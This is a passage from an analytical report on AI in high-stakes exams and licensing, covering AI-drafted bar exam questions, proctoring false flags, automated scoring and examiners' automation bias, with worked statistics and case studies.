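| Scoring a weekly college quiz worth 2% of the course grade | Low | High-risk, because the score counts towards a final grade |

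In the first four cases, a certifier that relies only on the legal category could give a licence exam the same controls as a practice test. A faulty face match, for example, could keep a nurse out of the exam for months even though the software is legally exempt. The stakes rating should set the controls even where the Act imposes none. For the weekly quiz, the body needs only a light control tier for its own purposes, but it must still meet the full legal duties once they apply.

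## AI that generates exam questions

Accreditors let AI draft exam questions if experts review the content, and the AI Act is unclear about drafting. Candidates therefore depend mainly on the credentialing body's own checks to catch bad questions.

### From specification to release

Credentialing bodies that write questions by hand follow much the same steps as those that use AI:

1. Staff specify the topic, the format and the expected level of competence, and turn these into a prompt.
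2. The AI drafts the question, the correct answer (the key) and the wrong answers (distractors).
3. Subject matter experts check that the key is right, that every distractor is wrong and that the question suits someone entering the occupation.
4. Reviewers look for bias, such as wording that makes a question harder for some groups for reasons unrelated to competence.
5. Candidates answer the question in an unscored trial.
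6. Psychometricians examine the answers and reject or repair questions that perform badly.
7. The body releases the remaining questions for live exams.

A vague prompt such as "write a question about ultrasound safety" leaves the AI to choose the specific topic and difficulty. A better prompt includes the relevant entry from the exam outline, an approved reference text and a description of what a barely competent sonographer should know.

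A credentialing body can use AI for only part of the drafting, and FSBPT suggests starting this way. An expert might write the question and the key, then ask the AI for distractors or an explanation of the answer. The expert still decides which answer is correct, but someone must check that none of the distractors is also correct.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The statistical check relies mainly on two numbers, difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of candidates who answer correctly, so a higher number means an easier question. Discrimination measures whether candidates who do well on the whole exam also do better on this question.

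Suppose ten candidates take an exam, and we compare the five highest scorers with the five lowest on two questions.

| Question | Correct in top five | Correct in bottom five | Difficulty | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 |

The questions are equally difficult, but only A helps identify the stronger candidates. Stronger candidates do worse on B than weaker ones, perhaps because its answer key is wrong or its wording misleads people who know the subject well. Testing programmes often correlate answers to a question with total scores instead of using this subtraction, but a negative value means the same thing.

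### California's February 2025 bar exam

In 2024 the State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, decided to offer its exam remotely, largely to save money. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) does not allow remote use of its multiple-choice questions, so the State Bar hired Kaplan, a company that also runs bar exam courses, to write new ones. *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (California State Auditor, 2026) found that this left six months to write and check the questions, whereas NCBE may take up to three years to do the same.

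Kaplan's contract did not list the topics within each subject, and in October 2024 staff at the State Bar of California found gaps and asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's psychometric consultant, to fill them. The State Bar's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*, a petition filed on 29 April 2025, explains that ACS wrote prompts for the missing topics and used ChatGPT to draft questions. ACS edited the drafts for structure but did not check them for legal accuracy, bias or suitability for new lawyers.

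AI drafted 29 of the exam's 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar scored 171 questions, and 23 of those (about 13%) were AI drafts. ACS had produced 11 of the 29 AI drafts for a trial exam in November 2024, where they were among the best-performing questions. The other 18 had not been trialed.

Few people knew that AI had generated exam questions. A programme director in the admissions office requested the questions by email and copied in the director of admissions. According to the California State Auditor, nobody told the executive director, the Board of Trustees or the Committee of Bar Examiners, which is responsible for the exam's content. Nobody still at the State Bar could say who had decided to use AI. The State Bar disclosed its use in April 2025, in a paragraph near the end of a news release, according to the Daily Journal. Bloomberg Law's *California Supreme Court Wants Bar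 to Explain AI Exam Questions* (2025) reports that the state Supreme Court's justices had not known either and asked for an explanation.

Panels drawn from 17 legal professionals, mostly law school staff and recently licensed lawyers, assessed the questions without knowing who or what had written them. One subject matter expert then edited the questions for legal accuracy, whereas NCBE uses 14 specialists, two for each of the seven subjects.

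The State Bar of California told the court that at least one expert had reviewed each question before the exam. This was true, but 23 questions from the November trial were left out of the expert's main review. He first checked them 12 days before the exam, during a final review of all 200 questions. He found six with possible legal errors and 60 that needed minor corrections, but staff had already printed and uploaded the exam.

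### How the AI drafts performed

ACS flagged 40 of the 200 questions for statistical problems after the exam. *Questions ACS Ventures Developed Exhibited Performance Issues at a Disproportionately Higher Rate* (California State Auditor, 2026) compares the questions by source. The table below adds figures from the State Bar's petition, and its last row is calculated from the petition's data.

| | AI drafts | Kaplan | First-year law exam |
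|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possible legal errors | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Average discrimination, all questions | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

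The AI drafts did slightly worse than the other questions among those that were scored, and the gap is wider across all the questions because the State Bar had dropped the worst ones from scoring. On one AI-drafted criminal law question, 34% of candidates chose the keyed answer, 50% chose another, and discrimination was −0.15. The key could be wrong or a distractor could be very tempting, and only an expert can tell which.

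The expert's final review did not mark any of the AI drafts as legally doubtful, even though six had negative discrimination. Conversely, two questions that had performed well in the November trial turned out to have possible legal errors. Expert review and statistics catch different faults, so neither can replace the other.

Seven of the 13 flagged AI-drafted questions still counted towards scores. The State Bar of California argued that questions outside its statistical targets could stay if they covered necessary topics and did not reduce the exam's reliability. Dropping 29 questions raised the reliability of the multiple-choice section from 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.80 or more is desirable. But reliability is measured for the whole section, so a high figure does not show that each question is sound.

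These results do not show that AI generally writes worse questions than people. With only 29 AI drafts, the underlying rate of flagged questions could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%, although even the low end is above the rates for the other sources. The sources also differed in subject and editing. Nearly half the AI drafts covered criminal law and procedure, where the State Bar had gaps to fill. Both the AI and human processes were rushed, but Kaplan's lawyers edited their questions several times and revised them after the panels' comments, while ACS gave its AI drafts only a structural edit.

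ACS produced the AI drafts, ran the review panels and analysed how the questions performed. The California State Auditor warned of a perceived conflict of interest. It also found the State Bar's question-tracking data to be of "undetermined reliability".

A systematic review cited in *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) found limited evidence on the validity and reliability of AI-generated assessments in real institutional use. A credentialing body considering AI-drafted questions should therefore run its own comparison, using AI and human questions on the same topics, editing both in the same way, and choosing reviewers who do not know which questions AI drafted.

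### The platform failures were a separate problem

Most candidates' complaints were unrelated to AI. About two thirds of the 4,231 people who took the exam did so remotely, on a platform run by Meazure Learning. In a survey by the State Bar of California, more than half of respondents said the platform crashed or froze during the multiple-choice section. Others lost time to typing delays, missing documents and poorly prepared proctors.

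Remedies for these failures raised the pass rate to 65.3%. The State Bar's psychometrician estimated that 36% would have passed without them. A lower passing score and estimated marks for missing answers added about 22 percentage points, and using the higher of two essay marks added 5.4 more. The remaining 1.9 points came from replacing weak marks on the performance test, a practical legal task, with estimates based on essay scores. The California Supreme Court allowed this change because of technological disruption. A year later, the pass rate was 30.8%, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026).

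The remedies probably both prevented false fails and increased false passes. A panel had judged that a minimally competent lawyer should answer 129 of the 171 scored questions correctly. The psychometrician recommended 120, partly to match past pass rates, and the Committee of Bar Examiners lowered this to 114 because of the disruption.

### What California changed

The court approved the scores on 2 May 2025 but remained concerned about the undisclosed use of AI. Bloomberg Tax's *California Justices Accept Bar Exam Scoring Despite AI News* (2025) reports that the court also ordered the State Bar to return to NCBE's multiple-choice questions for the July exam.

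In June 2025 the Committee of Bar Examiners approved a plan to recruit 21 subject matter experts, three per subject. A State Bar framework from November 2025 requires the Board's approval before anyone uses AI to draft bar exam questions. In December the court approved rules for choosing panel members, who had previously come largely from staff contacts.

The state legislature also ordered an audit. The California State Auditor concluded in July 2026 that using AI to write questions "was not inherently problematic", but that the State Bar had no transparent process for it. The auditor recommended:

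- one standard review process for all questions, whatever their source, with enough time to make corrections
- separate contractors for writing, checking and scoring, or formal oversight where one contractor has several roles
- a policy that makes staff refer substantive changes to senior leaders and governing bodies

The State Bar agreed to every recommendation, but it may not need all of them because, six days after the audit, the court approved a switch to NCBE's new NextGen exam starting in July 2028. The committee must also propose a California-specific component by 26 February 2027, according to California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam* (2026). If the court adopts that component, the state will again need its own questions.

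### How one wrong key changes results

A flawed question can affect everyone who takes the exam, so even a generating use may need strong controls.

Suppose 2,000 people take a 100-question exam with a cut score of 70. On one question, the right answer is B, but the answer key lists C. The error takes a point from everyone who chooses B and gives one to everyone who chooses C. It changes the outcome only for people right at the cut score.

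| Score with the correct key | Candidates | Answer chosen | Recorded score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 42 of 60 | B | 69 | Fail instead of pass |
| 69 | 9 of 60 | C | 70 | Pass instead of fail |

One wrong letter in the answer key changes 51 results, with 42 people wrongly failing and nine wrongly passing. These errors do not cancel out, because the people who wrongly fail get no benefit from those who wrongly pass. Testing more people does not help either, since the same mistake would change 510 results among 20,000 candidates with the same spread of scores.

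If essay examiners make independent errors, sometimes marking a little harshly and sometimes a little generously, adding more examiners tends to bring a candidate's average mark closer to the right one. Repeating machine marking with a wrong answer key doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong mark each time.

AI can also repeat a flaw across questions. If a model relies on an outdated treatment guideline, it may write five questions that reward the old answer. A candidate who learned the current guideline could then lose five points. Reviewers who see the questions weeks apart may not notice the pattern. Reviewing all the drafts on one topic together makes the repeated error easier to spot.

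A credentialing body that finds a wrong answer in the key before releasing results can correct it and rescore everyone. If the question has no defensible answer, the body can drop it, but must then recalculate the cut score for a shorter exam. In both cases, candidates have still lost the time they spent puzzling over the question.

### Controls for low, medium and high stakes

On the illustrative grid, California's question drafting would have been in Tier 3, because 165 of the exam's 200 questions were not trialed. The controls below are suggestions, and those for medium stakes go somewhat beyond the grid's minimum.

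| Stakes | Oversight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a practice quiz | One expert approves each question, and learners can report mistakes | A small trial batch and a log of reported errors |
| Medium, such as a software micro-credential | An expert answers each question before seeing the key, and a second expert checks a sample | Difficulty and discrimination after each sitting, before results go out |
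| High, such as a nursing licence | Two specialists answer each question independently, a third settles disagreements, and separate reviewers check for bias | An unscored trial, a comparison with human-written questions and a final statistical check before results go out |

After the February exam, the State Bar of California proposed having a third specialist settle disagreements. Asking experts to answer before they see the key is useful because seeing a plausible key first can lead them to believe it is correct.

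NCBE includes 25 unscored questions among the 200 on its exam, so it can test new questions under real conditions without affecting anyone's score. This is harder for small programmes, because if only 20 people take an exam, one person's answer changes a question's estimated difficulty by 0.05, and the estimate of its discrimination is even less stable. These programmes can combine results from several sittings, but until they have enough data they must rely more on expert review.

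### When drafts outnumber reviewers

AI can draft exam questions quickly, but experts still take as long to review each one. If a credentialing body generates 600 drafts and a careful review takes ten minutes per draft, its experts need 100 hours. If they have only 25 hours, they must either spend two and a half minutes on each draft or carefully review only 150.

If 10% of the drafts have a serious fault, experts who catch 90% of the faults would miss about six in 600 drafts. If haste and tiredness cut their catch rate to 70%, they would miss 18. With 150 drafts and a 90% catch rate, they would miss one or two. A credentialing body should therefore set the number of drafts by the review time it has, not by how many the AI can produce.

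Time pressure may have weakened review in California, although the state's records can't separate fatigue from other causes. A single expert reviewed the questions in eight batches. The California State Auditor's figures imply that he had already approved four of the six questions in which he later found possible legal errors.

A credentialing body can measure its reviewers' attention by planting questions with known faults among the drafts. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted questions in the first hour and 14 of 20 in the fourth, shorter sessions are better. Staff must remove the planted questions afterwards, so each one needs a hidden label in the question bank.

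Software can also screen the drafts. Yaacoub and colleagues tested a "traffic-light" system on 500 AI-generated computer science questions. The AI explains why its keyed answer is right and each distractor is wrong, and separate models check the question. The system then certifies the draft automatically, sends it to a person or rejects it. They report that this reduced instructors' workload, but warn that an AI's explanation can be fluent and partly incorrect.

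A credentialing body could use such a system to reject weak drafts and choose which ones experts see first. If the system certified questions automatically, the AI would move to the deciding level, because those questions would not need an expert's approval.

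## AI that supports examiners and invigilators

Once an exam starts, AI can flag possible cheating to an invigilator or a doubtful mark to an examiner. A credentialing body needs to know how often these flags are wrong, because a false one can put an honest candidate through an investigation.

### From recording to finding

Monitoring software records a candidate's face, voice and computer activity and looks for signs of cheating. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues explain in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* how one widely used product does this:

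1. It measures events such as a second face, a loud noise, head and eye movements, or copying and pasting.
2. It looks for abnormalities, meaning behaviour that differs from the average for the group taking the test.
3. It weights the measures, counts the abnormalities and produces a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 35 or less is low and 60 or more is high.

The institution chooses the weights, so the same recording can produce different scores. In one experiment, a student scored 36 on the default settings and 62 on stricter ones.

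Other tools analyze how people type. The online Duolingo English Test uses a model that measures how long a candidate holds each key and pauses between keys. According to *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025), these timings help the model distinguish people who are composing an answer from people who are copying one. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024) describes another of the test's checks, which compares written answers with web pages and answers from past sessions.

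A flag is only a reason to look at the recording. The process suggested below is consistent with Melconian's advice that trained people review every flag and that no adverse outcome be based on a flag alone.

1. A trained reviewer watches the recording and closes the case unless it shows independent evidence of a breach.
2. The body sends the candidate a notice that names the rule, the time and the evidence.
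3. The candidate replies, perhaps to explain a disability or a faulty camera.
4. Someone who did not do the first review weighs both sides and writes a finding with reasons.
5. The candidate can appeal.

Review should come before the notice because an accusation does harm even if the body later withdraws it. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites research in which students who had faced cheating proceedings described "mess, stress and trauma".

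### Why most flags can be false

Suppose 10,000 people take an exam and 1% of them cheat. The software catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest candidates. Only 80 of the 575 flagged candidates, about 14%, cheated. Most of those flagged are honest because honest candidates outnumber cheats 99 to 1.

If c is the share of candidates who cheat, d the share of cheats the software catches and f the share of honest candidates it flags, then:

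share of flagged candidates who cheated = (c × d) / (c × d + (1 − c) × f)

The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Flagged candidates who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| False flag rate halved to 2.5% | 80 | About 248 | 24% |
| Software catches every cheat | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 5% of candidates cheat | 400 | 475 | 46% |

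Halving the false flag rate helps more than catching every cheater, although three quarters of the flags are still false. The last row shows why a credentialing body can't judge how much to trust a flag from a vendor's accuracy figures alone. A flag's reliability also depends on how common cheating is, which the body rarely knows.

Cheating may be far more common than 1%. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic. If 30% of candidates cheated, about 87% of those flagged would be guilty, but the software would still flag 350 honest candidates. The surveys also covered students, who may behave differently from people seeking a licence.

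An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose the 10,000 candidates belong to two groups that cheat equally often, and the software catches 80% of cheaters in both. It wrongly flags 4% of honest candidates in Group A and 9% in Group B, perhaps because it detects some faces less reliably.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| True flags | 64 | 16 |
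| False flags | 317 | 178 |
| Flagged candidates who cheated | 17% | 8% |

The overall false flag rate is still 5%, but Group B makes up a fifth of the candidates and gets more than a third of the false flags. A flag on a Group B candidate is also half as likely to be right as a flag on another candidate.

### California's October 2020 bar exam

California held its first online bar exam during the pandemic. The State Bar of California counted 9,301 examinees, 8,920 of them remote. ExamSoft's software recorded candidates and later ran each recording through an AI tool that flagged anomalies. A human proctor also reviewed each recording. Candidates had to keep their eyes in camera view throughout sections of 60 to 90 minutes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021).

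Before the exam, the State Bar promised that software would make no findings and that at least four layers of human review would come before any final decision that a candidate had broken the rules. Cantil-Sakauye (2020), then California's chief justice, relayed this promise to law school deans who had objected to the software.

The table uses figures from ABA Journal's *While many jurisdictions had few or no online bar exam testing violations*.

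| Stage | Candidates | Share of online candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the exam online | 8,920 | 100% |
| Flagged for review | 3,190 | 35.8% |
| Received a violation notice | 432 | 4.8% |
| Found in breach by 8 January 2021 | 47 | 0.5% |

The State Bar had dropped 379 of the 432 notices, and six cases were still pending. (Bloomberg Tax reports 429 notices.) These figures do not measure how many people cheated, because the software may have missed some cheating and a candidate could break a webcam rule without cheating.

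Many notices concerned technical faults or harmless behaviour. Lawyers for the candidates said notices mentioned eyes briefly out of view and failed microphones. One man's notice described him as "not present" during exams he had completed, and the State Bar later cleared him.

Erin Joyce, a lawyer who represented some of the candidates, claimed the State Bar had sent notices before anyone reviewed the flagged files. A State Bar spokesperson said staff had reviewed the flagged videos first, and managers then looked for "clear and convincing evidence" in the cases with notices. Either way, the promise of four reviews applied to the final decision, not the notice, so a candidate could be accused before all four had taken place.

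Other states using remote exams acted on far fewer cases. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote candidates, or about 0.25%, and Texas, which had 1,116, sent fewer than 20 notices. ExamSoft let each jurisdiction define a violation, so differences in rules and review may explain the gap more than differences in candidates' behavior.

For the next exam, in February 2021, California planned more realistic practice exams and a clearer explanation of the notices, but no major fixes. Its later procedure is stronger in some respects. Under the State Bar of California's *2024 Chapter 6 Notice Guidelines Administrative Hearings*, which interpret rules amended in June 2025, many candidates can request a hearing at which the State Bar must prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence.

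However, the guidelines allow no hearing for a candidate who leaves the webcam's view outside a scheduled break. The penalty is a zero for that session and a referral for a moral character check. The guidelines call this violation "indisputable", but the 2020 case of the man marked "not present" shows that a candidate can have good reason to dispute it.

### What experiments have found

Bergmans and colleagues tested whether Proctorio could catch people trying to evade it. They recruited 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and asked six to cheat and five others to act nervously. The software flagged none of the 30 students. Human reviewers caught one cheat and wrongly suspected one honest student. Several cheats used virtual machines, which run a second, hidden computer inside the first, and neither the software nor the reviewers noticed.

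Six cheaters are too few to give a reliable detection rate, since a system that catches 39% of such cheaters would still miss all six about one time in 20. These students also knew more about computers than most candidates do. Still, the result shows that a clean report is weak evidence of honesty when a candidate is technically skilled.

In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) studied about 357 students who took real exams under Respondus Monitor, which gives each recording a low, medium or high priority for review. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority, and women with the darkest skin were the most affected. Unequal priorities do not prove unequal false flag rates, since behaviour could differ between groups, but they are a good reason to measure those rates.

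Human review does not remove every error. In the newest of these experiments, in 2025, Belzak and colleagues planted fake copy-typing flags among the real ones that Duolingo's proctors review. For each of two rounds, they chose 170 sessions in which neither the AI nor a proctor had found anything wrong. The candidates already had their scores, so the experiment could not harm them.

Between the rounds, Duolingo rewrote its guidance for proctors. They could no longer cite irregular typing, which was what the AI flagged, and could uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour on the video.

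| Test takers | Fake flags rejected, old guidance | Fake flags rejected, new guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 71% |
| Western (American, Canadian, French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Proctors became more accurate, but still upheld 29% of the fake flags. They also rejected more genuine flags (13%, up from 9%), and nobody knows how many of those candidates had cheated. The nationality groups had only 15 to 30 people per round, so their percentages are uncertain. The improvement may also have other causes, because the rounds took place months apart and used different sessions. All three researchers worked for Duolingo.

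If reviewers upheld 29% of the 495 false flags in the earlier example, they would wrongly find 144 honest candidates in breach, more than the 80 cheats the software caught. Duolingo estimates a false flag rate of about 1% for its own model, which would reduce the wrongful findings to about 29. Real false flags could be harder to reject than planted ones, because something unusual in the session triggered them.

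Reviewers can introduce bias of their own. *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that proctors were less likely to report violations by people of a nationality similar to their own. Decisions based on AI signals seemed less prone to this bias than those based on human evaluation alone, although the researchers consider this finding tentative.

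### When a risk score shapes the review

A suspicion level of 62 works as a recommendation if the reviewer sees it or if it sets the order of review. Respondus Monitor lists high-priority recordings first, so the instructor knows how the software rated a recording before watching it. A credentialing body can keep this use of AI at the supporting level by hiding the suspicion level, shuffling the recordings and reviewing each one in the same way.

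A score has more influence when it determines how closely staff review a recording. In the Twente experiment, staff watched the whole recording if the suspicion level was above 30, only the moments the software had marked if it was from 21 to 30, and made a spot check if it was 20 or below. A score of 18 was in effect a recommendation to clear the student, and the reviewer had little chance of finding a reason to disagree. If staff reviewed only the highest scores, the software would be at the deciding level, because it alone would clear everyone else.

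*Argus* (2026) describes a university tool that looks for AI use in programming coursework and ranks students for staff to review. The paper defends ranking as a practical necessity because students made 381,748 separate changes to their code in one term, far too many for staff to check. The tool's developers accept some missed cases because a student who cheats undetected harms only their own learning. That reasoning doesn't apply to a nursing licence, where a false pass can harm patients.

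According to its blog, the Duolingo English Test avoids the problem by having trained proctors review every session. A body that cannot afford this could pay volunteers to cheat in trial sessions, which measures the detection rate better than checking a random sample of unflagged recordings. In the starting example, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged candidates cheated, so a sample of 500 would include about one of them and reveal little about missed cheats.

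### The automated second reader

Some testing programmes have two examiners score every essay, which is expensive. An automated second reader replaces the second examiner for most essays:

1. An examiner scores the essay.
2. The software scores it separately, and neither sees the other's score.
3. If the two scores are close, the examiner's score stands.
4. If they differ by more than a set amount, a second examiner scores the essay.
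5. The final score comes only from the human scores.

Using software to flag essays for a second examiner is a supporting use, and it saves much of the cost of having every essay marked twice. If 1,000 candidates write one essay each and the software's score differs enough from the examiner's to flag 80 of them, the programme pays for 1,080 readings instead of 2,000. The second examiner should not know that an essay was flagged, because that would cast doubt on the first score. The programme can prevent this by mixing in essays on which the two scores agreed.

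The check fails when the examiner and the software make the same mistake. If both give too much credit for length, a long essay with little substance gets a high score and no second reading. The extra essays mixed in also help because a second examiner can catch errors that the first examiner and the software both made.

The same software moves up to the deciding level if its score counts towards the result. For years ETS, which runs the TOEFL iBT English test, scored the test's writing tasks by combining a human rater's score with one from its e-rater software. If an examiner gives an essay 4 and the software gives it 3, the score stays at 4 when the software is only a second reader, but falls to 3.5 when the two scores are averaged. A candidate who needed a 4 would then miss it, although no person judged the essay to be worth less. A programme could switch to averaging by changing one line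 of its scoring rules, without changing the model.

### Ranking complaints against licence holders

Licensing boards also investigate complaints about people who already hold a licence. Up to 70% of complaints about nurses lead to no regulatory action, according to van der Gaag and Jago. *Regulatory Decision Making for Nurses* (2024) presents their prototype for sorting these complaints. Their team built the prototype from 5,700 disciplinary cases from Texas, the UK and Australia.

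The prototype shows a case manager the text of the complaint, a predicted risk category, the words the prediction was based on, and links to similar cases and relevant rules. It leaves the last column blank for the case manager's decision. Finding similar cases and rules is a supporting use. The predicted risk is a recommendation despite the blank column, because it proposes an answer to the question the case manager has to decide. If a board closed complaints predicted to be low-risk without reading them, the AI would be deciding them.

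In a test on 1,241 cases, the models were significantly more accurate than a simple baseline that always picks the most common category, but beating that baseline is weak evidence that they are safe. If 70% of complaints were low-risk, a system that rated every complaint low-risk would be 70% accurate and miss every dangerous nurse. A board therefore needs to know what share of the serious complaints the system rates as low-risk. The team tested for gender bias but had too little data to test for racial bias. The training data also included earlier staff's risk ratings, so the system may repeat their mistakes.

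### Oversight and evidence by stakes

The suggestions below apply the illustrative control tiers to supporting uses. A high-stakes use moves to Tier 4 if a risk score limits who gets a proper review.

| Stakes | Oversight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a practice test | Alerts carry no penalty, and a named person handles complaints | A short trial to see whether the alerts make sense |
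| Medium, such as a software micro-credential | A trained reviewer checks each alert against the recording or essay, and candidates can reply before any finding | The false flag rate, and how often the automated second reader finds a real marking error |
| High, such as a nursing licence | As for medium, with a second reviewer who repeats a sample without seeing the alert or the first verdict, and a hearing for every disputed finding | Staged cheating, planted false flags, error rates for each group, and a second human score for some essays on which the software agreed |

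Candidates on a practice test have little reason to cheat, so a credentialing body should ask whether it needs to monitor them. In a high-stakes exam with few candidates, the error rates for each group will be too uncertain to rely on. The body can ask the vendor for results from other clients. Until it has enough data, it should uphold a flag only when the recording shows the breach.

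## AI that recommends a score or an outcome

An alert gives an examiner something to check, while a proposed score also gives her an answer. Her ability to change that answer protects candidates only if she notices when it is wrong.

### From a response to an accepted score

A typical process has four steps:

1. The AI receives the candidate's response and the marking criteria.
2. It proposes a score, usually with a reason for each criterion.
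3. An examiner reads the response and compares it with the proposal.
4. She accepts or changes the score, and only then does it count.

AI can recommend an outcome in the same way. If Dana applies to renew her certificate, the AI might compare her portfolio with the renewal rules and recommend refusing her application because she has too little recent practice.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) sets two useful conditions for such systems. An examiner should be able to trace each score to a specific criterion, and the system should flag uncertain or inconsistent cases. The AI also needs the same evidence as the examiner. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave higher marks than physicians for physical examination skills, perhaps because it had only transcripts and notes while the physicians also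 watched videos.

The AI's reasons need checking as well as its score. For *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers checked 3,851 AI-marked answers. Over 90% of the AI's scores were within one point of the reviewers' scores, but the reviewers judged about 11% of its evaluations incorrect. The AI sometimes penalised valid methods that the criteria did not list. It also gave too much credit to some answers that followed the expected steps but contained faulty reasoning, a mistake that an examiner who skims could easily repeat.

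AI scores can correlate closely with human scores and still be consistently biased. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a university workflow in which a person reviews every grade before it enters the official record. Across 20 papers, the AI and human totals correlated at 0.97, so they ranked the students in almost the same order. But the AI's totals were on average 0.68 marks higher, which could turn a narrow fail into a pass.

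### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen. It can happen with a colleague's score as well as a machine's. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. An examiner makes an error of commission if she accepts a high score despite seeing a dangerous mistake in the answer. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the mistake because the AI did not flag it.

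*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, measures anchoring by asking people for an estimate before and after they see the AI's:

reliance on AI = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Suppose an examiner gives an essay 70, sees that the AI proposes 60, and settles on 64. She has moved 6 of the 10 points towards the AI's score, so her reliance is 6/10 = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the proposal, and 1 that she adopted it. Moving towards the AI's score is a mistake only if that score is worse than hers.

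### What experiments have found

The experiment closest to exam scoring is by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

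| Proposed mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who kept the 5 would have been off by three points, so roughly half to two thirds of the error remained after review, whatever the label. When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, after adjusting for the teachers' subject and county. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

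Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment cannot show how much better they would have done without one. Each also marked only one invented exercise. Real essays are harder to judge, which could make examiners either rely more on the AI or think more for themselves.

Medical experiments show that wrong suggestions can lower accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

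| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose the number of wrong suggestions, so the study does not show how often such mistakes happen in practice.

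AI suggestions can make people agree more without improving every judgement. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed ear conditions from 21 images. With AI support, their accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and their agreement rose to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But accuracy was lower on the three images with deliberately wrong suggestions than on the other 18, and AI support widened that gap. Higher agreement among examiners is therefore weak evidence of better scoring, because they may all be moving towards the same AI suggestion.

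The influence of AI scores on human examiners can also be useful. *Large Language Models as Examinees and Graders*, a pilot study of simulated surgery oral exams, proposes adding AI graders to human panels as "calibrating anchors". The AI graders would make examiners more consistent, but any error in the AI's scores would then spread through the panel.

Showing reviewers the AI's reasons does not reliably help them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgement, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The drop was not statistically significant for raters who saw only the judgement. Raters may find a wrong judgement more convincing when it comes with a detailed case.

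Few studies compare scoring with and without an AI proposal, but the registered experiment *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) set out to test how a chatbot changes teachers' marking of real student work. Evidence on feedback is more encouraging. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports a randomised trial with 354 students, who revised their essays better when teaching assistants used AI suggestions. The gain was equivalent to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

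Staff can also save time by reviewing AI feedback instead of marking by hand. *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* reports a small pilot in which generating and reviewing AI feedback on 20 quizzes took about 67 minutes, compared with 2.8 hours for marking by hand. Staff amended the feedback on eight of the quizzes. In four of those cases, the feedback had major faults, such as omitting a critical drug reaction.

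### Whether people and AI do better together

The newest synthesis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, but they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. If an AI scores essays more accurately than examiners do, having examiners review its scores could therefore be more accurate than human scoring but less accurate than using the AI's scores unchanged.

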